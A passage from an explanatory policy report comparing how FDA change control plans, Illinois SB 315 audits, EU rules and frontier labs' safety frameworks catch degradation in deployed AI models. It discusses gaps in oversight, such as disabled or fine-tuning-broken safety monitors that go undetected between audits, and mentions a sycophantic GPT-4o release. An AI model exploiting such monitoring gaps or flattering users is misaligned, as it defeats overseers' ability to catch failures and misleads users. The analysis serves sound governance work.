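6. If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover needs a new application.

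Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was one of the first devices with a change control plan for future modifications. The software shows nurses and other users how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA highlighted the maker's use of a change control plan in its January 2021 action plan for AI devices.

These plans let a company repair an ageing model without waiting for a review, but the quality of the repair depends on the acceptance scores set at the start. If each version only has to beat a fixed score, the device can lose accuracy with every update until it reaches that score. If each version only has to come close to the one before, small losses can add up without limit, as in the earlier example of bio-creep.

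A plan also applies only when the company decides to change something. It doesn't by itself require anyone to detect a decline in an unchanged model, although the FDA can attach monitoring conditions to a particular device. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, and the FDA publishes many of these reports. But if a risk score drifts from well calibrated to 30% too high, there may be no single event that looks like a malfunction.

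The FDA has recognised this gap. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which metrics and data sources to rely on and what should trigger a new assessment. The request creates no new duties, and it covers much the same questions that NIST's workshops had left open.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and places its heaviest duties on the large ones. The law addresses catastrophic risks, so it does not cover errors such as a chatbot misstating a returns policy.

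Illinois requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and assesses its internal controls, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the audits examine model risks and mitigations. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance", which fits Skadden's description better. An auditor may therefore never test a model, and could approve a company for keeping modest promises.

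Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" on its website within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The summary could easily leave out that a filter was off for several months, even if the full report mentions it.

The law also requires a developer to publish a transparency report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer must review its safety framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, says that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that the requirements for transparency reports and audits start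 a year later.

California and New York have similar laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an audit. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for staff concerns, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for the company's directors. The channel may bring a deliberately disabled monitor to light faster than the audit, because an engineer who knows about it doesn't have to wait for the auditor's next visit. It would not help with a gap that nobody inside the company has noticed.

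### One audit, six releases

In 2026 Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus in 229 days, or about one every eight weeks: 4.6 on 5 February, 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 in late May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September. At this rate, around six new versions would appear between one annual audit and the next. An auditor who tested only the newest model would miss most of them, as well as every change to prompts, harnesses and serving software in between.

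Defenders of annual audits can reply that auditors can examine how the company makes its updates, so they don't need to test each version. Accountants similarly check a company's controls and a sample of its invoices. Suppose a developer makes 200 updates a year and skips the required tests on 20 of them. An auditor who pulls the records of 20 random updates has nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one that went untested. The auditor can also check whether the monitors' logs have gaps and how long the company took to respond to alarms. This kind of audit works well with frequent updates because the sample hardly needs to grow as the number of updates does.

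The reply is good, but it applies only to failures in which a company doesn't follow its process. An auditor with a checklist would have found every step complete before the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The auditor would have had to judge whether the tests suited the risks to see that they measured the wrong things. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "best practices", so whether they make that judgment will depend on what the phrase is taken to include.

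The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters would have been harder for an audit to find. An annual audit on a random date would have had an 11 in 12 chance of falling within the gap. But the company's risk assessment left out the contractor traffic, so an auditor who started from it might not have known that the traffic existed. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to ask for a full list of the ways into the model and compare it with the list of filters.

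Audits also come too late to limit the damage from a short fault. All three of the Claude Code faults began and ended within about seven weeks. An annual audit can help a company handle the next fault better, but somebody else has to notice a fault while it is happening.

### Company policies

Several developers have published policies on when they will test their models for dangerous capabilities. Early versions used numerical thresholds, often measured in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods.

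| Policy | Early trigger for new tests | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Each doubling of effective compute (December 2023) | New frontier models, unexpectedly large gains, or significant changes in how people can use a model (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Each sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning (May 2024) | Regular tests with no fixed multiple, and reviews of some large internal deployments (February and September 2025) |
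| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements (October 2024) | Risk reports every three to six months (February 2026) |

A model can become much more dangerous when it gains a new tool, even without extra training. OpenAI's later wording covers that case better than a compute multiple does, so dropping the numbers was not necessarily a step backwards. But outsiders could in principle have caught a company breaking a numerical promise, and it is much harder to show that a company has failed to test "regularly". Anthropic replaced its compute trigger with a calendar interval, which is easier to check because anyone can see whether a report has appeared.

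These triggers mostly apply when a model becomes more capable, but degradation usually makes it less capable. In Duan's experiments, routine fine-tuning made many activation probes unreliable, and a company could damage its own probes this way without crossing any capability threshold. A quality fault like those in Claude Code would not trigger a new test under any of the three policies either. The companies may well retest their monitors anyway, but the policies give outsiders little reason to expect it.

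None of the three policies, in these versions, seems to specifically require the company to tell the public when it turns a monitor off. Anthropic disclosed its eleven-month gap only after closing it. OpenAI told customers about the gap in its audit log after customers had reported it.

The state laws may give these policies more force. DLA Piper says developers covered by the laws in California, New York and Illinois must comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that turns off a monitor named in its framework may therefore be breaking the law, and in Illinois an auditor should look for this kind of breach. But a company can reduce its legal risk by describing its monitors vaguely. Developers can also redact some of what they publish, though according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

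The table compares what each regime requires, using the versions of the company policies described above. The state laws can make parts of those policies binding.

| Regime | Calendar duty | Event that triggers a check | Duty to keep monitors running |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider sets its own test interval; certificates last up to four or five years | Substantial modification, unless planned in advance | Yes, for the system's lifetime |
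| EU, code for the most advanced models | Framework review every year; updated report every six months, with exceptions | New model, or a change that undermines the safety case | Yes, for those who sign |
| US medical devices with a change plan | None in general | Each planned change; any significant change outside the plan | Only if the FDA sets it for that device |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Independent audit and framework review every year | New or substantially modified model | Only as far as the developer's framework promises it |
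| Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months | Mainly a significantly more capable model | No specific duty to disclose a lapse |
| OpenAI | No fixed interval | New frontier model, large gain in capability, or major change in use | No specific duty to disclose a lapse |
| Google DeepMind | "Regular" tests, with no fixed interval | Signs that a model is nearing a dangerous capability | No specific duty to disclose a lapse |
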